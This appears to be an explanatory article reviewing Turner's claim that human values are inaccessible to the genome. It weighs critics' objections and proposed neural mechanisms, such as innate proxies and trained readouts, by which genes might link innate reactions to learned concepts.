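The concept of Rita already has this kind of grounding, because Byrnes learned it by seeing and hearing her. But it lacks a connection to an innate circuit elsewhere in the same brain. A brain could therefore solve Harnad's problem completely without solving Byrnes's. For instance, a robot that recognised Rita perfectly might not react to her opinion of it.

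Harnad's account offers some support for Turner's first premise. Harnad accepted that some of the brain's feature detectors may be innate, but argued that most must be learned, because evolution could hardly have produced detectors in advance for every category people would need.

### Whether people learn the concepts

Some psychologists and philosophers reject the first premise for at least some concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, supporters of *massive modularity* believe the mind consists of many specialised systems that evolved for particular tasks, and typically that these systems contain innate concepts. A famous example is a proposed module for detecting cheaters, which would cover one of the things Turner considers inaccessible. The encyclopedia lists Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett's *Resolving the debate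 on innate ideas* (2005) among the defences of this position.

Turner starts from learned concepts and infers that genes cannot attach motivations to them directly. *The Co-Evolution of Concepts and Motivation* starts instead from evolved motivations and infers that some concepts must have evolved with them, because any evolved motivation needs concepts to connect it to the world. An evolved fear of predators, for example, would be useless to an animal that could not recognize a predator.

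How much this weakens Turner's argument depends on what counts as a concept. A mouse can flee from an expanding shadow without knowing what a hawk is, and Turner accepts that such circuits can be innate. They may be enough to explain many evolved fears. An innate concept of a predator in the cortex would be a more serious problem for the argument, especially if it formed at a fixed location and learning only added detail. The evidence for such a concept is weak. The human right amygdala's preference for animals is suggestive, but it was found in adults, and monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop normal face patches.

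Many supporters of innateness now make a different claim. Peter Carruthers's *Innateness in Mind*, which the University of Maryland announced in June 2026, explains that current versions of the view mostly concern learning mechanisms specialised for one kind of content. A child could inherit a special ability to learn about people without the neurons that represent a particular friend being predictable. The first premise is therefore most open to doubt for broad categories such as faces, animals or other people, and very secure for individuals and for recent inventions such as wills and insurance policies.

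### Predictable addresses that are too coarse

The second and third premises both depend on how precise an address has to be. The table applies the earlier evidence to each scale.

| Scale | Is the address predictable before learning? | Would it be enough to detect one concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Often. The best single point for faces lay within the face regions of 78.6% of adults | No. A region's millions of neurons represent many things |
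| Voxel | Only partly. Even identical twins' layouts differ by a few millimetres | No. A voxel contains over 100,000 neurons |
| Single neuron | Apparently not. Neurons on the same electrode can respond to unrelated people and places | Only roughly. One neuron may respond to several things |
| Direction in population activity | Not as far as anyone knows. Codes have similar geometries in different people, but a readout needs different weights | Yes, with the right weights |

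The argument fails if "address" changes its meaning between the premises. Some regions have predictable addresses, so the second premise is false if it refers to regions. The third premise is true only if the address is precise enough to distinguish the concept from others. A more careful second premise is that no address *precise enough to pick out the concept* is predictable before learning. The evidence supports this fairly well for concepts such as a friend or death.

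The argument is weaker for faces in general, because genes might be able to hardwire a crude face detector by connecting a circuit to the usual location of the cortex's face regions. That circuit could help an infant attend to people, but it couldn't identify a particular person.

The third premise also assumes that the detector's wiring is fixed in advance. A detector that learns which neurons to take input from does not need them to be in a predictable place, although it does need the kind of training signal that Byrnes asks about. Most proposed ways around Turner's argument reject this premise.

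### Impossible or only unlikely

Turner's title calls human values inaccessible to the genome, and much of the essay uses the word "cannot", but Turner's probability estimates are less absolute. Turner first estimated a less than 4% chance of a circuit that checks whether someone is thinking about other people. After talking with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, Turner raised the estimate to about 8%, now for the claim that genes have access to several interesting mental events. In late August 2022, Turner lowered it to 3%.

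Turner partly attributed the last change to a dispute from the 1950s. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had treated pecking in newly hatched chicks as innate, but the psychologist Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. The dispute is a good reason to ask how an apparently innate behaviour develops, but it has little bearing on whether development could make the address of a learned concept predictable. Turner's percentages are personal judgments with no calculation behind them, best taken as a sign that even Turner does not consider such circuits impossible.

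Storage space does not rule them out, since the genome could easily hold the address of one neuron. Nor would a pointer have to work in everyone. Suppose it works in a share p of the people who inherit it and gives each of them a benefit b, while in everyone else it reacts to the wrong thing at a cost c. Natural selection would favour it if

pb > (1 − p)c

Natural selection would favour a pointer that worked in 80% of people as long as the harm from a failure was less than four times the benefit of a success. Variation between brains therefore does not by itself rule out a pointer. For a pointer to a single neuron, however, the probability of success is likely to be tiny. A random neuron in the medial temporal lobe has at most about a 0.1% chance of helping to represent a given concept, and at that rate the benefit of a success would have to be more than 999 times the harm from a failure.

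Selection could also favor one address over another only if it worked better. If any of a million neurons is equally likely to help encode the concept of death, a mutation that moves the pointer from one neuron to another makes no difference on average. So a precise hardwired pointer is very unlikely for most learned concepts. A molecular marker that reliably ended up on the right neurons would change that, but nobody has found one.

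### The word "inaccessible"

Several early readers thought Turner's wording was too strong. They argued that a method one person calls roundabout could also be called direct specification. Turner replied that the claim concerns a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death and not otherwise. By this standard, a trait can develop in nearly everyone without genes specifying it directly. Turner's example is the edge-detecting cells in early visual cortex, which Turner thinks emerge reliably because they are useful for learning to see.

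This definition clarifies the claim but makes it narrower than the title suggests. One critic proposed asking instead whether a genetic change could alter a single item on Turner's list and nothing else. A gene that changed only how people think about seeking power would be evidence of fine genetic control, whatever the mechanism. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied that the mechanism is what matters to them, because they hope to use something like it in AI.

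The proposed test would be hard to carry out in any case. Most human traits depend on many genes with small effects, and each gene affects many traits, so researchers would struggle to show that a gene had changed one way of thinking and nothing else.

### The argument from blindness

Turner considers one way a concept's address might be predictable after all. Perhaps everyone's edge detectors form in the primary visual cortex, shape detectors form in a regular place relative to those, and the concept of a person forms in a regular place relative to both. Genes could then direct a fibre to that relative position.

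Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit aimed at the usual position would miss their concept of a person. Yet blind people care about others as much as sighted people do. Turner infers that no such circuit exists, or at least that it is not an important reason people care about one another.

This assumes more reorganisation than some studies have found. In people born blind, parts of the visual cortex respond to speech, but the layout of responses to different categories in the ventral temporal cortex resembles that of sighted people. Nobody has shown that the concept of a person moves to a different part of the cortex in blind people. Even if it did, several circuits could contribute to caring about others, and one that responded to voices would work normally in a blind person.

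The evidence from blindness shows that any such circuit would have to tolerate large changes in what the surrounding cortex does, but it does not justify Turner's claim that the blindness argument is decisive. The main argument does not depend on the blindness argument, because sighted people's brains already differ too much for a fixed cortical position to pick out a particular person.

### Heritable values

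*The heritability of human values*, by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, criticises *shard theory*, Pope and Turner's theory that simple innate rewards shape people's values through learning. Miller calls this a relatively "blank slate" view and argues that the evidence from behaviour genetics contradicts it. Twin studies of 17,804 traits, most of them behavioural, found an average heritability of 0.49. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40% and reports that religious and moral values are heritable too.

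But heritability does not show how genes act. Genes could influence political views through general traits such as anxiety or curiosity. Byrnes points out that genes that affect taste can influence whether someone likes a particular brand of chocolate without containing any information about the brand. When a commenter objected that heritability could not support the conclusion, Miller asked what other measure of genetic influence would be better. The commenter couldn't name one, but the lack of a better measure doesn't make heritability evidence of how genes act.

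Miller also argues that if people learned their values on top of a few innate rewards, the heritability of those values should fall with experience, whereas the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. Byrnes finds the rise unsurprising. Someone with an innate leaning towards authoritarian ideas might never hear them while growing up, but an adult meets more people and reads more, and so has more chances to find appealing views. Some innate rewards also change with age. For example, sexual desire increases at puberty. Pope expects genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values.

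Turner had written that genes cannot scan a brain to find the concept of death. Miller's other main objection is that genes never need to scan what they build. They produce slightly different bodies, and natural selection keeps the versions that work. Miller argues that, by Turner's reasoning, genes could not build a spine or a retina either.

A gene that improves one person's spine will usually have a similar effect in that person's children, because the signals between cells that build a spine are much the same in every embryo. But a mutation that happened to connect a fear circuit to one person's concept of death would probably connect it to something else in the next generation.

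Miller makes a stronger case when he defends the study of what human motives evolved to do. Turner's argument limits how genes could produce jealousy or love of family, but it does not show that these motives have no evolved function. Miller also cites Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's decades-old point that genes can leave out information the environment reliably supplies. Children do not need to inherit a theory of falling objects, for example, because things fall wherever they grow up. Nearly all children also grow up around faces and voices, so genes could rely on those as well.

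## Ways a genome might still reach a learned concept

Most of Turner's critics propose that genes supply something simpler than the location of a person's neurons for death, such as a rough destination for a bundle of fibres or a signal that trains other neurons. The link to the concept would then form later. Some of these proposals rely on processes known to occur in brains, while others would need mechanisms that nobody has observed.

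### Wiring to a whole region

Genes could direct fibres from the usual site of the face regions to an innate circuit. The genes would need to specify only a rough map position or a cell type for the fibres' origin, and a target. The face regions would then learn about faces from experience and send their output along the existing fibres.

Fibres of this kind exist in macaques. The front of the inferior temporal cortex, which contains some of the face patches, projects to the amygdala, and some amygdala neurons respond to faces. But the amygdala learns throughout life, so these fibres may simply deliver the information it learns from.

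A circuit could add up all the activity in a region without distinguishing individual neurons, but different concepts can produce the same total. In the toy example, the thought of death produces firing rates of (9, 1, 4) in Anna and (4, 9, 1) in Ben, which total 14 in each, but the thought of lunch also produces a total of 14 in each. For the same reason, a pooled signal from the face regions could not show whose face was present.

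One commenter on Turner's essay suggested a more ambitious version, in which genes supply a coarse model of the world with rough categories such as "other humans", and later learning adds detail. Innate rewards could then depend on these categories, but not on concepts that come only from later learning. Such a brain might care about people in general from the start, but would still need another way to single out a sister.

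### Specifying a concept by examples

Another commenter, drawing on a discussion at Eleuther, an online AI research group, argued that genes could define a concept by examples. The genome might encode a handful of pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect a circuit to whichever neuron responded most strongly to them. The commenter did not expect this to be literally true, but argued that the examples only have to pick out the best match among the concepts a brain already has, wherever the neurons for that concept are.

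A genome could store example images, since ten black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels take 2,560 bits, which fit in 1,280 base pairs. The difficulty is that something would have to present the images to the visual system after the person had learned about trees, compare the responses of a huge number of neurons, and connect to the one that responded best. It is easier to imagine a circuit that uses innate cues as its examples. Each time a cue fired, the circuit would strengthen its connections to whichever cortical neurons were active.

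A few examples would be enough to exclude unrelated neurons. Suppose there are a billion candidates, about as many neurons as in the medial temporal lobe, and each unrelated one has a 1% chance of being active during any given example. The expected number active during all *k* examples is:

10⁹ × 0.01ᵏ

That is 10 neurons after four examples and 0.1 after five. Related concepts are much harder to exclude. If 20 of them each have a 90% chance of being active during any given example, about seven will be active in all of the first ten. It would take 29 examples to bring the expected number below one, and no number of examples would be enough if a related concept always accompanied the cue.

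Abstract concepts pose a further problem. Suppose the innate cues for death are a motionless body, cold skin and the smell of decay. A person comes across three dead animals, which trigger the cues, and later reads a will, listens to a doctor's bad news and eats lunch, none of which do. The circuit gives each candidate a point whenever it is active with a cue and takes one away whenever it is active without one.

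| What the neurons represent | Active with a cue | Active without a cue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A corpse | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Being awake | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the circuit counted only the first column, it could not select one of the three. Subtracting the second column makes it select the corpse, because thoughts of death also occur when there is no body to see or smell.

The commenter thought that genes could specify death more abstractly, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others powerless. Turner replied that many of these ideas are also inaccessible to the genome. The proposal therefore works only if the ideas can be reduced to cues that an innate circuit can detect, and for death those cues pick out something narrower than the concept itself.

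The commenter noted that very young children endanger themselves without apparent fear, as one would expect if they couldn't fear death until they had learned the concept. A third participant replied that a hardwired fear should appear as soon as children grasp the idea of death, yet they often have to be told that death is bad and is not just a long sleep. People might also dislike death simply because it would prevent everything else they want. The commenter conceded that fear of death could develop from other fears, but still thought that genes could specify some of those fears by example.

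### Marking the target with an innate proxy

An *innate proxy* is a simple cue that an innate circuit can detect and that usually accompanies something evolution favoured responding to. Jacob Cannell, whose ideas Byrnes discusses in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, thinks that brains use such cues to find learned concepts, which he calls proxy matching.

In this account, genes build a crude detector and set a critical period, a limited time during which the detector can shape connections. Whenever the detector fires during this period, a circuit becomes linked to the learned representation that is active at the same time. The detector only needs to distinguish the target from the other things an animal is likely to meet at that age. Later, the more precise learned representation takes over from the detector.

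Cannell's main example is imprinting. Baby geese become attached to a conspicuous object they see about 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and follow it. In nature the object is almost always their mother, but geese have also imprinted on people, boots and boxes. Cannell suggests that a chick's innate detector responds to something like a large moving thing that stays nearby. Once the chick has learned what its parent looks like, it follows only that parent or a very good imitation.

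There is some evidence that learned and innate preferences depend on separate systems. In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn and colleagues found that damage to one part of a chick's forebrain impaired its learned preference for an object such as a red box, but largely spared a general preference for hen-like shapes. In Byrnes's sketch of how the two systems might interact, an innate visual circuit in the midbrain sends a teaching signal to an adjustable circuit during the critical period, and the connections stay as they are when the signal stops. Byrnes presents this as plausible, but had not read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

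Turner objected that imprinting relies on things the animal can see and hear, which genes could always access. This fairly describes a chick following a visible hen, but Cannell's claim also concerns what the link can do after imprinting. Some human concept cells respond when a person is only keeping something in mind. If the chick's learned neurons did the same, an innate circuit connected to them would respond when the chick thought of the hen. Following behaviour alone cannot show whether this happens.

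A proxy for being cheated is much harder to find. Turner considered using the bodily signs of anger but found this implausible. The anger usually comes from realising that one has been cheated, so it depends on the recognition it is supposed to explain.

Cannell suggests that evolution could build complicated reactions in stages. For jealousy, innate cues would first attach attraction to a particular person. Signs of interest between that person and someone else, such as smiles, glances and touches, would then help pick out the idea that the person is attracted to a rival. Cannell treats characteristic mistakes as evidence that the brain uses such cues as proxies. For instance, people get angry at inanimate objects, and relatives raised apart can lack the usual inhibition against sexual attraction to each other, apparently because growing up together serves as a cue for kinship.

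These mistakes suggest that simple cues matter, but they do not show that an innate circuit ever becomes linked to a concept. A cue could instead trigger a reward directly, and ordinary learning would then favour whatever led to the reward. A chick could learn to seek its mother this way without any innate circuit connecting to the neurons that represent her. This account is close to Pope and Turner's shard theory. The commenter who distinguished the two mechanisms expects that brains use both.

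If the connections freeze after the critical period, they can't adjust to later changes. A parent's attachment to a newborn, for example, has to last as the child grows up, even though almost every cue that first identified the baby changes. Drift in the neural code would cause the same problem even if the child's appearance never changed.

### Learning to predict the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks that Turner's puzzle overlooks how much evolution had achieved before the cortex existed. Organisms without neurons seek food and avoid danger, and early animals already had circuits that regulated hunger, mating and defence. Evolution could then connect newer brain areas to these circuits through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state.

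Kulveit draws on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and acts to make some of the predictions come true. Genes might fix one prediction in advance, such as "not hungry". When the body signals hunger, the prediction is wrong. The brain then corrects the error using whatever it has learned about kitchens, shops and money, so genes would not need to encode those concepts.

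In a later review, Kulveit called *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* influential but confused. Kulveit argued that the cortex learns partly by predicting bodily signals, so its concepts are linked to the older circuits from the start. Anyone can check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing the fear response.

Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed these older circuits, but asked whether anyone knows that they give genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. Turner had seen no evidence that would justify confidence, and neither of them cited an experiment that settles the question. The imagined attacker shows that a thought can produce a bodily reaction, which Turner never denied. They disagree about how the connection forms, and several of the other proposed mechanisms would produce the same reaction.

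Prediction is also only part of an explanation, because the cortex could predict a racing heart without causing one. For the thought of an attacker to set off the reaction, the prediction has to reach the older circuit, and that circuit has to respond to it.

Bodily signals are not very specific, either. A heart can pound because of fear, exercise or infatuation, so a circuit that received only this signal could not distinguish being attacked from climbing stairs. Turner did not see how such signals would make love of family easier to specify. Bodily signals seem most useful for motives that have a distinctive bodily state, such as hunger.

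### Training a readout during life

Byrnes proposes how a reaction could spread from something an innate circuit detects to a thought about it. The main example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is a spider. An innate circuit in the brainstem detects a skittering shape and makes the person jittery. The circuit also sends a teaching signal to an adjustable readout, probably in or near the amygdala, that learns to predict the reaction from cortical input. Eventually the readout can trigger the reaction itself, so hearing that a spider is behind you is enough to make you nervous.

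A standard learning rule shows why this needs no fixed address. Let xᵢ be the activity of cortical neuron *i* and wᵢ the weight the readout gives it. The readout's output is y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, and the innate signal s is 1 if the detector sees a spider and 0 if it does not. After each event, every weight changes by:

Δwᵢ = η(s − y)xᵢ

The learning rate η sets the size of the change. Suppose a spider produces the activity (1, 0) in Anna's brain and (0, 1) in Ben's, while a mug produces the reverse. All weights start at zero and η is ½. After one spider, Anna's weights are (0.5, 0). After three, they are (0.875, 0), while Ben's are (0, 0.875). Both readouts now give 0.875 for a spider and 0 for a mug. Anna and Ben inherited the same detector and the same rule, and in each brain learning strengthened the connection from the neuron that responds to spiders.

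The readout can also follow drift. If Anna's spider code later moved to the second neuron, three more spiders would raise that neuron's weight to 0.875. The first neuron's weight would fade as that neuron fired with no spider present. This works only if the innate detector keeps firing from time to time, so the readout would not be corrected if Anna never saw another spider.

Imagination could undo the learning. When Anna thinks about a spider, the innate detector does not fire, so the rule would halve the weight, as it does after a false alarm. Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this by setting the learning rate to zero or nearly zero unless the person is attending to what they are looking at. The readout would still respond to imagined spiders but would learn little or nothing from them.

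Attention also affects which concept the readout learns. If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, the readout could wrongly connect the reaction to the singer. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem prevents this by turning the eyes and head towards the spider and forcing attention onto it, so that the person is thinking about the spider by the time the readout updates.

A reader objected that this isn't selective enough, because someone who sees a spider drop onto an old exercise bike in a basement doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepts that the person learns something about the bike, the basement and even the lighting, but thinks each effect is usually too weak to notice. Under the rule above, one encounter with a spider on a bike would give both concepts a weight of 0.5. Three uneventful encounters with the bike would then reduce its weight to about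 0.06, and three more encounters with spiders elsewhere would raise the spider's to about 0.94. The readout could never separate two things that always occurred together.

### Reading another person's feelings

Social reactions need a different kind of teaching signal, because no brainstem circuit can detect an insult or a compliment as such. In Byrnes's account, innate detectors for other people respond to cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking. Together they switch on a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that means roughly "this is about another person". A trained readout can later switch on the same signal when the person is absent.

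The next step is to work out how the other person feels. Suppose someone sees a colleague, Zoe, who looks stressed. A readout has already learned, from the observer's own experience, which cortical activity goes with being stressed. Byrnes suggests that seeing Zoe briefly shifts attention away from the observer's own body. The cortex's representations of feelings then settle into whatever best fits Zoe, and the readout signals stress. Because the signal for another person is also active, the innate circuit can treat the stress as Zoe's. The learning rate is zero at that moment, so the readout does not unlearn its connection even though the observer is calm.

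An innate circuit could then produce compassion or spite. If it classes Zoe as a friend, the observer finds her pleasure rewarding and her displeasure unpleasant. If it classes her as an enemy, the effects reverse. The reaction is stronger when an encounter seems important, such as one with a boss, because the observer is more aroused. Byrnes thinks the same circuit could also make people want to be liked, because it responds strongly to eye contact. Someone making eye contact is usually thinking about the observer, so the pleasure the circuit detects then is often pleasure at seeing the observer.

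Much depends on whether thinking "she is happy" activates enough of the same neurons as being happy oneself. One reader doubted this because a feeling seems very different from a statement about someone else. Byrnes draws an analogy to juggling, where "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts that both use the concept of juggling. This makes some overlap likely, but the overlap may not be strong enough to trigger an innate reaction.

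The proposal is also inherently limited, because it would let innate circuits react to what other people seem to feel but not directly to what they see or believe. The hypothalamus has its own signals for arousal and pain, but it could not use the information that someone is looking at a saxophone. Caring about a friend fits this account fairly well, but the sunk-cost fallacy does not, because it is a reaction to wasted money rather than to another person's apparent feelings.

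The evidence is stronger for the general mechanism than for these social circuits. Mice can learn to flee or approach when researchers activate an arbitrary set of piriform neurons, so trained readouts can link a reaction to neurons that were not genetically specified. Byrnes cites work in which rats freed only the trapped companions they were friendly towards, but acknowledges that the rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the account as a sketch.

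This proposal can also account for people born blind. Their innate face detectors would get no input, but voices and touch could still train the readout, wherever their concept of a person formed. Turner's conclusion about hardwired pointers would still hold, because the innate part of the system responds only to cues, and learning connects those responses to the concept.

### Matching by geometry

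Different people's neural codes have similar geometries, and one commenter thought that genes could use this. Some neurons, such as those that respond to heat on the elbow, are in predictable places and could serve as landmarks. If genes also specified how similar other concepts are to these landmarks, a circuit could locate a concept from those similarities, much as a surveyor locates a hilltop from its distances to known points.

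Engineers can do something like this with artificial networks by describing each item in terms of its similarity to a set of anchor examples. A brain might do it with a two-stage circuit. In the first stage, innate signals for heat, sweetness or a friendly touch would each train a readout to indicate how closely the current thought resembles that experience. In the second stage, a circuit with innate weights would respond to a particular combination of these readouts. The first stage is the kind of training that Byrnes describes, so only the second would be new.

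With few landmarks, different concepts can have the same similarity to every landmark. Suppose two landmarks have the activity patterns (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). The patterns (2, 1, 2) and (2, 1, −2) both have a cosine similarity of 2/3 to the first and 1/3 to the second, so a circuit that received only these similarities could not tell them apart. A third landmark in the right direction would separate them, but a code with hundreds of dimensions could need hundreds of landmarks.

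The relations would also have to be the same in everyone. That may be roughly true of the relation between a dog and a cat, but the relation between death and warmth could depend on a person's religion, or on whose deaths they have witnessed. Label-free matching doesn't need landmarks, but it requires a reference table of distances, a large sample of the new brain's activity and a search through possible pairings. The genome could hold such a table, since 100 concepts have only 4,950 pairwise distances, but nobody has found a process in the brain that could carry out the search.

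### How the routes compare

| Route | Is the concept's address fixed in advance? | What teaches the link? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring to a region | Only the region's rough position | Nothing, since growing fibres make the connection | Reacts in the same way to every face |
| Examples | No | Stored examples or innate cues | Chooses a related concept, such as a corpse instead of death |
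| Innate proxy | No | A crude detector during a critical period | Attaches to the wrong thing, such as a boot |
| Bodily signals | No, but the pathways from the body are | Signals such as hunger or a racing heart | Confuses situations that feel alike |
| Trained readout | No, but its output pathway is | An innate detector, repeatedly during life | Reacts to things that often accompany the cue |
| Geometry | No, but the landmarks are | Similarity to the landmarks | Confuses concepts with the same similarities |

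Several of these routes could work together. Fibres from a face region could bring the amygdala a broad sample of activity, a crude face detector could provide the training signal, and learning could then select the weights that suit that individual's brain.

An experiment could help distinguish a trained link from a fixed one. Researchers might silence an animal's innate detector for its own species while the animal grows up, leaving its eyes and cortex working. A fixed connection from the cortex should still produce the usual social reaction, but a readout that needed the detector for training should not. Researchers would first have to find the detector. Byrnes suggests that they then trace its fibres and test their targets one by one.
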